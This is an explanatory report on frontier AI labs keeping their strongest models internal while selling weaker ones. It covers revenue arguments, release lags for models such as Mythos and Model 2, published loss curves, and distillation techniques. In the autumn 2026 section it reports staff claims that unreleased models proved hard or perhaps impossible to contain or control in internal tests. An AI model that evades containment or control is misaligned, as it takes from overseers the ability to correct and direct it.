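# Selling trailing AI models while keeping the strongest for internal use

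## What does it mean to sell a trailing model and keep the best one?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies sell access to their models and also use models in their own work, increasingly to help build the next model by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. A lab could keep its strongest model for research and sell a trailing model, meaning one clearly weaker than the best model its own staff use. Whether it could afford to do this depends on where its money comes from.

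### How a frontier lab earns money

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists several sources of revenue for labs that do not let the public download their models: subscriptions to consumer services such as ChatGPT Plus, fees for adapting a model to one company's needs, and charges for use through an API, the interface by which customers' software calls a model. API customers usually pay per token, which is a fragment of a word. Labs also sell finished products built on their models. Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* recounts that the tool competes directly with Cursor, a coding app that runs largely on Anthropic's models and is one of Anthropic's best customers.

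In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* (2026), an analyst put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80% and called that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", because most of these customers pay for what they use. Customers who pay this way can switch to a rival quickly, which is part of why labs worry about having the best model on the market.

Training a model and running it to answer requests (inference) both require enormous amounts of matrix arithmetic, and the same specialised chips can do either job. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) mentions in passing that labs give their employees large computing clusters for training and serving models. A chip that is answering a customer is not available to train a model or to run the lab's best model for its own researchers. Sales therefore bring in money for future chips but take up chips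 the lab has now. A smaller model needs less hardware per answer, which gives a lab a reason to sell small models even if it doesn't want to hold back its largest one.

### The revenue link

The revenue link is the claim that labs' need for sales forces them to release models close to their best. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Research at the frontier needs a great deal of money.
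2. That money has to come from sales.
3. Sales on the necessary scale require the lab to offer its best model, or something close to it.
4. So the lab has to sell something close to its best model.
5. So the lab's internal capability cannot run far ahead of what the public can use.

The high cost of research is hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives an unusually good view of one lab's finances. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it as showing that Anthropic has committed to pay for roughly $800 billion of computing power.

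Money must come from sales only in the long run. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion in hand, so it could have gone some time without selling much. But its computing commitments are about six times that cash, and investors presumably put money in because they expect large sales later. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, reports from the same filing that Anthropic's sales rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

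Labs may have ways to earn money other than selling access to their models. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that a model can be worth more to a lab to use than to sell, because an advantage shrinks as more firms share it and because the lab doesn't have to split the proceeds with a customer. Stix and colleagues similarly expect that income from selling access could become small compared with the gain from automating a lab's own researchers. If either is right, the second premise fails, and the lab needs neither trailing models nor customers. This possibility is more radical than selling trailing models, and so far more speculative.

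The argument depends most on its third premise, that sales depend on offering the best model. "The best model" could mean the best one the lab has or the best one on the market. Customers can only compare models they can buy, so a lab six months ahead of its nearest rival could sell a model four months behind its internal best and still offer the strongest one available. If the rival were two weeks behind, it could not. On the second reading, the revenue link depends on how close competitors are, and a lab with a comfortable lead doesn't have to sell its best model to keep its customers. The link holds regardless of rivals only if customers would buy much less of an older model even when nobody sells a better one.

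*Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) suggests that labs might stop selling their strongest models widely. One commenter objected, asking how labs would keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another answered that the public could keep receiving better and cheaper models through further training and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) without ever getting the largest. Nardo answered that revenue might keep growing on models of the existing level because more organisations would learn to use them. The second commenter thus expects the models on sale to keep improving while staying behind the best, whereas Nardo's answer allows them to stop improving for a while because demand has not caught up with them.

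Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) argues that coding agents are the first large market that will keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence. It still predicts that labs will bring their best models to the API later and later, to save scarce capacity for higher-margin uses and to stop rivals from distilling the models, with the effects becoming clear over five to ten years.

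A lab that needs revenue from its best model can still keep the model to itself. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (2026) suggests that a lab with a narrow lead should use its strongest models to build and sell software products that competitors cannot match with older models. The article acknowledges that this would probably destroy the lab's API revenue, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

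### Why the link matters if AI spreads slowly

People who expect AI to change society gradually are among those with the most at stake in this argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the leading version of that view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, they distinguish between the invention of a technology, the innovation that turns it into useful tools, and its diffusion through society. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion, most of which is still to come.

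Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later restated the core of the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a lab develops it, and that the long chain of steps between the two gives institutions many places to intervene. Deployment is also different from diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

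If labs depend on sales to fund research, and sales grow only as fast as organisations learn to use the product, then slow diffusion also slows research funding. And if labs must sell models close to their best, the public gets each new capability soon after the lab does and has time to react to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the technology and would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves. Their case does not rest on labs' need for revenue. But they read OpenAI's emphasis on usability in GPT-5 as a sign that companies are reluctantly accepting that success comes through products and adoption.

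If a lab could earn enough by selling trailing models, the premise that adequate revenue requires selling a near-best model would be false. Diffusion could then be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, with hospitals and law firms spending years learning to use old models, while their fees funded research on systems that nobody outside the lab had seen. Many of the usual obstacles to adoption also look weak in a lab's own research, since the users built the tool. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as upstream of external use because what a lab does with its best model now determines which products exist later, and how soon.

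Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that whatever a lab invents in private still has to spread through the outside world, which happens slowly, before it does much good or harm. That seems right for medicine or law, but less clearly so for AI research. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, becomes real.

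### Four ways to hold a model back

A lab that wants to limit public access to its best model can delay the release. It can also train a smaller model on the best model's outputs and sell the smaller one. It can sell the best model with safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals, that block certain uses. Or it can sell or lend the model only to a short list of approved organisations.

Late release and distillation both produce a trailing model in the strict sense. With late release, customers buy the previous model while the lab keeps the new one in-house. A distilled model is smaller and usually weaker than the one it was distilled from. Either way, the model on sale is weaker at almost everything, and the lab finds out whether customers will pay for less than its best.

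Selling the best model with safeguards is different from selling a trailing model. Someone who uses the safeguarded model to write contracts or fix a website gets its full ability and pays accordingly, so the lab still earns from its best system. The distinction is less clear when the safeguards cover the work in which the lab wants an advantage. One commenter on Nardo's essay reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable blocked any work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), even on toy models, and others said it had passed their questions to an older model, Claude Opus. Another commenter said they had used Fable to study small language models for about two million tokens without trouble. Fable was in effect a trailing model for the people whose work it blocked, but not for most customers.

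Restricted access also leaves the model at full strength, but fewer customers can buy it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to organisations in technology and critical infrastructure, while the models it sold generally in that period were weaker. A lab can therefore restrict its best model to a few customers and sell a trailing model to the rest. Restricting access and selling only a trailing model differ a good deal in whether revenue depends on the best model. A lab that earned enough from a hundred approved customers would still depend on its best model for revenue, and would have shown only that a lab can sell its best model without offering it to the public.

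Nardo categorizes the subject from the outsider's perspective and adds two further obstacles: prices or rate limits that keep outsiders from using a model as heavily as staff do, and the lack of any way for outsiders to train it for their own purposes. Either can leave outsiders worse off than staff even when the lab has released all its models.

### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define "internal deployment" as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper define it in nearly the same words but also require the system to be doing work rather than still under construction.

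Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that a lab uses for privileged tasks. These are the tasks that shape the lab's own research and infrastructure: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluation, safety work and keeping the core systems running. The definition includes models that customers can also buy, because a regulator who wants to know how much freedom a model has inside a lab, or who checks the changes it makes to training code, has the same concern about those models. For models that outsiders cannot get, they prefer the name "unreleased models". They accept that these carry risks of their own, since outsiders can hardly judge how capable such a model is or what someone could do with it if they stole it.

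Charnock and colleagues probably have the better definition for oversight. It works less well for the revenue link, because it would count a lab as a heavy internal deployer even if the lab did all its research with a model anyone could buy and so had no private advantage. From here on, this report uses "internal deployment" in the exclusive sense, and an internal model is one that a lab's staff use for real work and that outside customers cannot buy. Models under restricted access fall in between. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) does not count a limited release to partners as public deployment, and the same rule makes sense for any comparison between a lab's models and those available to the public.

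### Time behind and capability behind

The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and four months later it had still not been generally released. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. This gap depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag, so a longer lag does not always mean a larger gap. People often quote the lag as if it were the gap because dates are easier to find.

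Nardo expresses insiders' advantage over outsiders as the ratio U(T)/U(T−δ), where U(T) is the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T and δ is the lag. If U grows at a steady exponential rate g, the ratio equals e^(gδ), which stays constant as long as the lag does. If the growth rate rises, the ratio rises too, even if the lag stays the same.

Nardo illustrates the algebra with projections from the AI Futures forecasting model, though the algebra does not depend on them. In June 2028, insiders are projected to work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and people using models three months older perhaps 2 times as fast, a ratio of 1.4. With the same three-month lag, the ratio grows to about 9 by February 2029 (84 versus 9 times as fast) and about 20 by May 2029 (1,700 versus 84). The projections are for software research and depend on one model's assumptions.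 Nardo expects them to overstate the difference for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work.

This report often measures gaps in capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152, but a score means little except in comparison with others. Epoch AI found in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months, or an average of 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the index. Together, these figures imply progress of roughly two points a month. If progress doubled to four points a month, the same four-month lag would mean a gap of 16 points.

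The ECI can show how far one product trails another, but not how far it trails a model kept for internal use, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that its comparison probably understates how far ahead labs are, since they sometimes keep more capable models unpublished. Outsiders depend on the labs' own disclosures to learn what staff are using in the meantime. For example, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) marks Mythos Preview by the date of internal access.

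## How far ahead of their products have labs' internal models been?

Outsiders can put dates to only a few of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have used privately, and Mythos Preview is the best documented. The table shows what is publicly known, with a dash where no such information was public by 5 December 2026.

| Model | First internal use | First public word | Restricted access | General release | Release lag |
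|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Unknown; pretraining ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | – | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of pretraining |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Leak on 26 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | – | None of its own; 15 weeks to its successor's release |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Some time before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | Unknown |
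| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | – | – | No release planned |
| Research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof | By November 2026 | November 2026 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI model behind hundreds of proofs | By November 2026 | Autumn 2026 | – | – | – |
| Internal model on OpenAI's loss chart | Plotted at November 2026 | 22 November 2026 | – | – | – |
| Three internal models on Anthropic's loss chart | Plotted at August, September and November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | – | – | – |

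OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. In between, it launched ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, on the much weaker GPT-3.5. Similar gaps had occurred before, and it would be a stretch to call this one holding back, since OpenAI spent much of the time testing GPT-4 and training it to behave more safely.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The company added that it did not plan to release anything as strong at mathematics for several months. Less than three weeks later it released GPT-5, a different model. The new flagship was therefore weaker at competition mathematics than the experimental model, though OpenAI did not say in its July announcement how the experimental model compared at anything else.

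### The Mythos and Fable timeline

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access. It then made the first early version available internally on 24 February 2026.

The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the announcement. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give defenders early access, so it was already planning a restricted release a month after staff started using the model. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work only. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating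 systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic worried that attackers would use it as readily as defenders. Its safety policy did not require the restriction.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on the same day for those who already had Mythos Preview. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the company restored access on 1 July.

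The partner release came six weeks after first internal use, and Fable 5 followed nine weeks later. The total gap was fifteen weeks, or eighteen if counted to the restoration of access on 1 July. Testing would probably have taken much of the first six weeks regardless of what Anthropic had decided about release. The next nine weeks are a better measure of how long Anthropic held the model back, because by then it was finished enough to give to other companies, though some of that time was spent building the safeguards that a general release needed.

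*Beware delaying public deployment* counted Mythos as still unreleased after four months. That is correct for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale. Fable 5 is a different model, and its release lag is unknown. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work before launch, but the company didn't say when they started. The fifteen weeks instead measure how long the public waited for a model from Anthropic about as good as the one its staff had received in February. This is arguably the more useful number for the revenue link, since customers care about what a model can do rather than which training run produced it.

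Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned parameters) as Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmark results, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a score of 161.29 for Mythos 5 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39) and a best score of 158.91 for any version of Mythos Preview (156.19 to 162.84). The intervals overlap heavily, but there is no sign that the public received a model weaker than Mythos Preview at ordinary work.

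For some kinds of work, the public did not catch up at all. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity or high-risk biology, Claude's apps pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 itself performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead in cybersecurity, where an Epoch AI index of about fifteen benchmarks put it roughly seven months ahead of trend. That figure compares Mythos Preview with AI models in general, so it does not directly measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, but it suggests that the gap was considerably larger in cybersecurity than overall.

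The filter that stops Fable 5 from helping with pretraining also covers chip design and the infrastructure for training across many machines. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers who may have weaker safety measures. Whatever the motive, the filter meant that the fifteen-week gap did not end on 9 June for outside teams trying to build a competing frontier model.

While customers waited, Anthropic followed its announcement of Mythos Preview by releasing Opus 4.7 and then, on 28 May, Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. These were trailing models in the strict sense, and Anthropic sold them in a year when its revenue grew very fast.

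### Model 2

By 15 July, five weeks after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's staff again had a stronger model than its customers did. The company disclosed this model, which it calls Model 2, in its latest Risk Report on 14 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that day. The Risk Report's cut-off date is 15 July, so staff may have been using Model 2 for some time before then.

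In the document that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but says the jump is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Another model, Model 1, is broadly similar to the two Mythos models, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Many unreleased models, like Model 1, are not better than the ones on sale.

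Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for agentic work (long tasks that a model does by itself) and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. An exploratory model can still be useful in-house without being worth turning into a product, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may instead be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors.

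Model 2's lead looks very different on two of Anthropic's measurements. On the AECI, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Mythos Preview 54.8%.

Part of the difference is a matter of units. Indices like the ECI assume that a model's score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its general capability rises:

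score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve is steepest at 50%, almost exactly where Mythos 5 was, so a small gain in capability can produce a large gain in score. Since a is about 0.34 per point, a lead of 1.5 points would lift a model from 50.3% to 62.8%.

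But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview doesn't fit it. Mythos 5 is 2.4 points above Mythos Preview on the AECI, so the same curve would put Mythos 5 at about 73% on the researcher test. It actually scored 4.5 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not bother to give it a full range of general skills, so that an average over many benchmarks understates its abilities. This seems the most likely explanation, since Anthropic describes Model 2 as stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others, as one would expect of a specialised model.

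Measurement error could also account for much of this result. The Next Web reports that the 1.5-point lead has wide error bars, and the interval for Mythos 5 alone spans eight points, so the true lead could be several points or nothing. Anthropic also acknowledges in the Risk Report, as quoted by Axios, that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A benchmark can't separate the best models once they get nearly everything right, so an index that relies on such benchmarks will tend to understate the gaps between strong models.

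Mowshowitz also infers that for internal purposes Model 2 must be several releases ahead, since Anthropic compared its improvement with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That seems too strong. Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2's improvement was smaller, and the comparison doesn't establish how much smaller.

If the researcher test is the better guide, in July Anthropic had a real private advantage in AI research while giving its customers a model nearly as good for most of what they do. The revenue link depends on a lab having to choose between keeping its best model and selling a competitive one. A model specialised for research would let a lab avoid that choice. But one model with noisy scores is weak evidence that labs can do this regularly.

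### The autumn of 2026

In autumn 2026, people outside the labs could see some of what unreleased models could do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems.

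These results leave little doubt that the labs had very strong mathematical models that nobody could buy. It is harder to say how far ahead of the public models they were, because a proof shows what a model achieved once, with whatever computing time and expert guidance it had. Measuring the gap would require giving a public model the same problem, computing time and guidance. The 2025 olympiad model presents the same difficulty, since it was also a research system that its maker demonstrated in a single subject.

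Mills makes a much broader claim. Her sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models "far more powerful" than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

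The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with these debates, some of them outside the companies, whom Mills does not name. With that many sources, outright invention is very unlikely. But alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than other employees do, so the report is better evidence that many staff are worried than that most are. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise. It could describe a model that is a year ahead, or one that is two months ahead at a time of very fast progress.

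An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither spokesperson disputed that their company has much stronger models in-house.

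In Mills's account, the main reason for holding models back is fear of what they might do. Nobody in it proposes keeping the best model private because trailing models earn enough. But under one solution she reports, frontier models would stay inside the labs and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics, which would test whether labs can earn enough without releasing their best models. Big Technology suggested much the same arrangement for commercial reasons.

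### What the loss curves add

Within two weeks of the Axios report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published data on unreleased models. The data shows pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Labs often express it as perplexity or the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released its figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support a proposal that labs use the measure to set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, which helps explain why labs had rarely done so. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with the same kind of curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

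Anthropic's curve includes three points labelled as internal models, for August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the charts. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's combined measure of capability. OpenAI's curve has one unreleased model, also from November.

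This is the best available support for what Mills's sources told her, because it comes from the companies and is backed by numbers. It confirms that at the end of 2026 each lab had at least one model beyond its best product, and that Anthropic's was ahead by a clear margin. It doesn't show how long the lag was, because a point at November may mark the end of pretraining or some later stage, and neither company has linked its internal models to a release date. Anthropic's August point also may not be Model 2, which staff were already using in July.

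Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a base model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Two products built on equally good base models can differ a great deal, so the combined capability score is the more informative of Anthropic's two charts here.

OpenAI's data is most useful for showing how much difference a given lag makes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI-testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model, so the acceleration does not come from mixing an unreleased model with released ones.

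A lag of fifteen weeks corresponds to a difference in log-perplexity of about 0.006 at the old rate and about 0.045 at the new one. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a difference of 0.08. A lab that held a model back for fifteen weeks in late 2026 could therefore have been ahead of its customers by more than half the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This is only a rough guide, because equal steps in loss need not mean equal steps in usefulness. The same summary of Pachocki's post reports that OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics at about 0.76, which suggests that fairly small differences at this end of the scale can matter a lot.

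Anthropic's figures from June put Mythos 5 above the company's long-run AECI trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this to mean that there had been one jump, followed by progress at the old rate. This doesn't contradict the sevenfold growth in the gap per week of delay, which comes from a different company, measure and month, but it would be a mistake to assume that the gap has grown that much everywhere.

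### Can a trend in the lag be shown?

The gaps of seven months for GPT-4 and fifteen weeks for Mythos don't show that labs now release their models faster, because they are measured from different points. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pretraining, while Mythos's fifteen weeks start when Anthropic's staff received an early version that had already been through some further training. Counting from the end of pretraining would make the Mythos figure longer by an unknown amount. The figure also depends on the end date chosen. From the date staff received the early version, it was six weeks to the partner release, fifteen to the launch of Fable 5 and eighteen to the restoration of access.

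The table also doesn't show that labs now hold models back for longer. Its bottom half is full of models with no release date, but any such list will have unreleased models at its recent end. A model that finished training in November has had little time to reach the public by early December, even if its maker intends to release it as soon as possible. Some of the newest models may go on sale within weeks, and others may never do so.

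The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders know about Mythos Preview's early weeks because of a leak and an unusually frank system card, about Model 2 because Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, about the mathematics models because their makers had results to announce, and about the November models because of an argument over safety standards. A model that staff used for three weeks before an uneventful release would not appear in this record. Mythos 5 is close to an example, since its launch date is public but the date internal use began is not. Missing such cases biases the record towards long and dramatic delays. A lab could also have kept a strong model entirely secret, which would bias the record the other way, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

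The problem remains if we compare capability instead of time, because internal models are often unfinished. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview is the highest score among several versions, and staff may have been using a different version in February. Model 2 didn't go through all of the usual testing. A model that scores poorly on general benchmarks in July might score much higher after another month of training, or its maker might abandon it.

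The available data therefore can't establish a trend in the release lag. The table does support the weaker claim that labs have sometimes had a better model than their customers for months, in 2022 as well as in 2026. OpenAI's loss figures also provide some evidence that a month's lead was worth more at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. Establishing a trend would require labs to publish, for every major model, the date staff first had wide access and that early version's score on a fixed index. Anthropic has given the date for Mythos Preview, but neither it nor OpenAI has routinely published this information.

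## How is a cheaper model for sale made from a stronger one?

A lab can use a strong internal model to make the model it sells, usually through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the stronger "teacher". In the original version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. Labs now also train students on reasoning the teacher has written out and on tasks it has created and graded.

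### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions engineers averaged, and both were too expensive to run for large numbers of users. The researchers wanted to transfer what such a system had learned to a network small enough to deploy.

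A network that classifies images produces a raw score, or logit, z_i for each possible answer i. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Ordinary training uses only the correct answer. The teacher's probabilities contain more information, because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. For a picture of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". At a temperature of 1, such small probabilities have almost no effect on training. Raising T flattens the distribution, which increases their effect.

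The student then learns to match the teacher's softened probabilities p_i with its own, q_i, at the same temperature:

loss = −T² Σ_i p_i log q_i + w × (ordinary loss on the correct answer)

The factor T² is there because the training signal from the softened probabilities shrinks as 1/T². The weight w is usually small. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when trained to match the teacher, so distillation closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.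 In speech recognition, a single student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten networks.

A language model also chooses from a fixed set of options, picking each token from its vocabulary, so the same loss can be applied to every token. This requires the teacher's probabilities and a student that splits text into the same tokens. A lab that owns both models can easily arrange this.

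### Learning from what the teacher writes

A developer can train a student model on the teacher's text alone. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher writes out its reasoning and a solution for each of a set of problems with known answers. The developer discards every attempt with a wrong final answer and trains the student to produce the rest. This is the dominant way to distil reasoning, because makers of proprietary models often withhold token probabilities and because different model families split text into tokens differently.

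Google sells distillation as a service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* trains the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and its "raw thoughts", the internal reasoning that leads to them. A rival distilling a public model without permission may never see that reasoning, and Axios reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 also passes requests about distillation to a weaker model.

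The best-known early example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese lab DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model, from a family of models with 671 billion parameters, to teach existing Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of Arabic language tasks, notes that the 32-billion-parameter student reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several standard benchmarks. These students were cheap to make because Qwen's developer had already paid for most of their training.

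### Setting and marking the work

A strong model can also produce the exercises that a weaker one learns from. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how labs do this for programming. A model invents tasks and writes many solutions to each, and the lab keeps the solutions that pass automatic tests. Where no test is possible, another model judges the work. A better judge produces a better training set, so a lab's strongest model is useful here even if the weaker model never imitates its style or reasoning. The process uses a lot of computing power because the lab discards many of the tokens it generates.

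The student can also learn from its own answers through on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which might never appear in a set of example answers. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites many recent papers on the technique, including the report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, an NVIDIA model whose training included it.

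### How much ability survives

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of how a teacher's quality affects its students. Working mostly at Apple, they trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on unseen text and found that one formula predicted the student's loss to within about 1%:

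L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other letters in the bracket are fitted constants. The bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so an unlimited student would end up exactly as good as its teacher. The multiplier g depends on how far ahead the teacher is:

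g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted. When the teacher is far ahead of the student, the second factor is close to 1 and g rises as the teacher improves. A better teacher then lowers the first term of the student's loss but raises the second. Past a certain point, the second term rises by more than the first falls, so improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Because of it, a lab's best internal model may be a worse teacher for its smallest product than a middling model would be.

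The study also shows that distillation is more efficient than training a small model directly on text only under two conditions. The student's training budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have some other use. Given enough data and computing power, a small model trained directly always catches up with a distilled one. A lab that would have to train a teacher merely to produce one student should use the whole budget to train the student directly.

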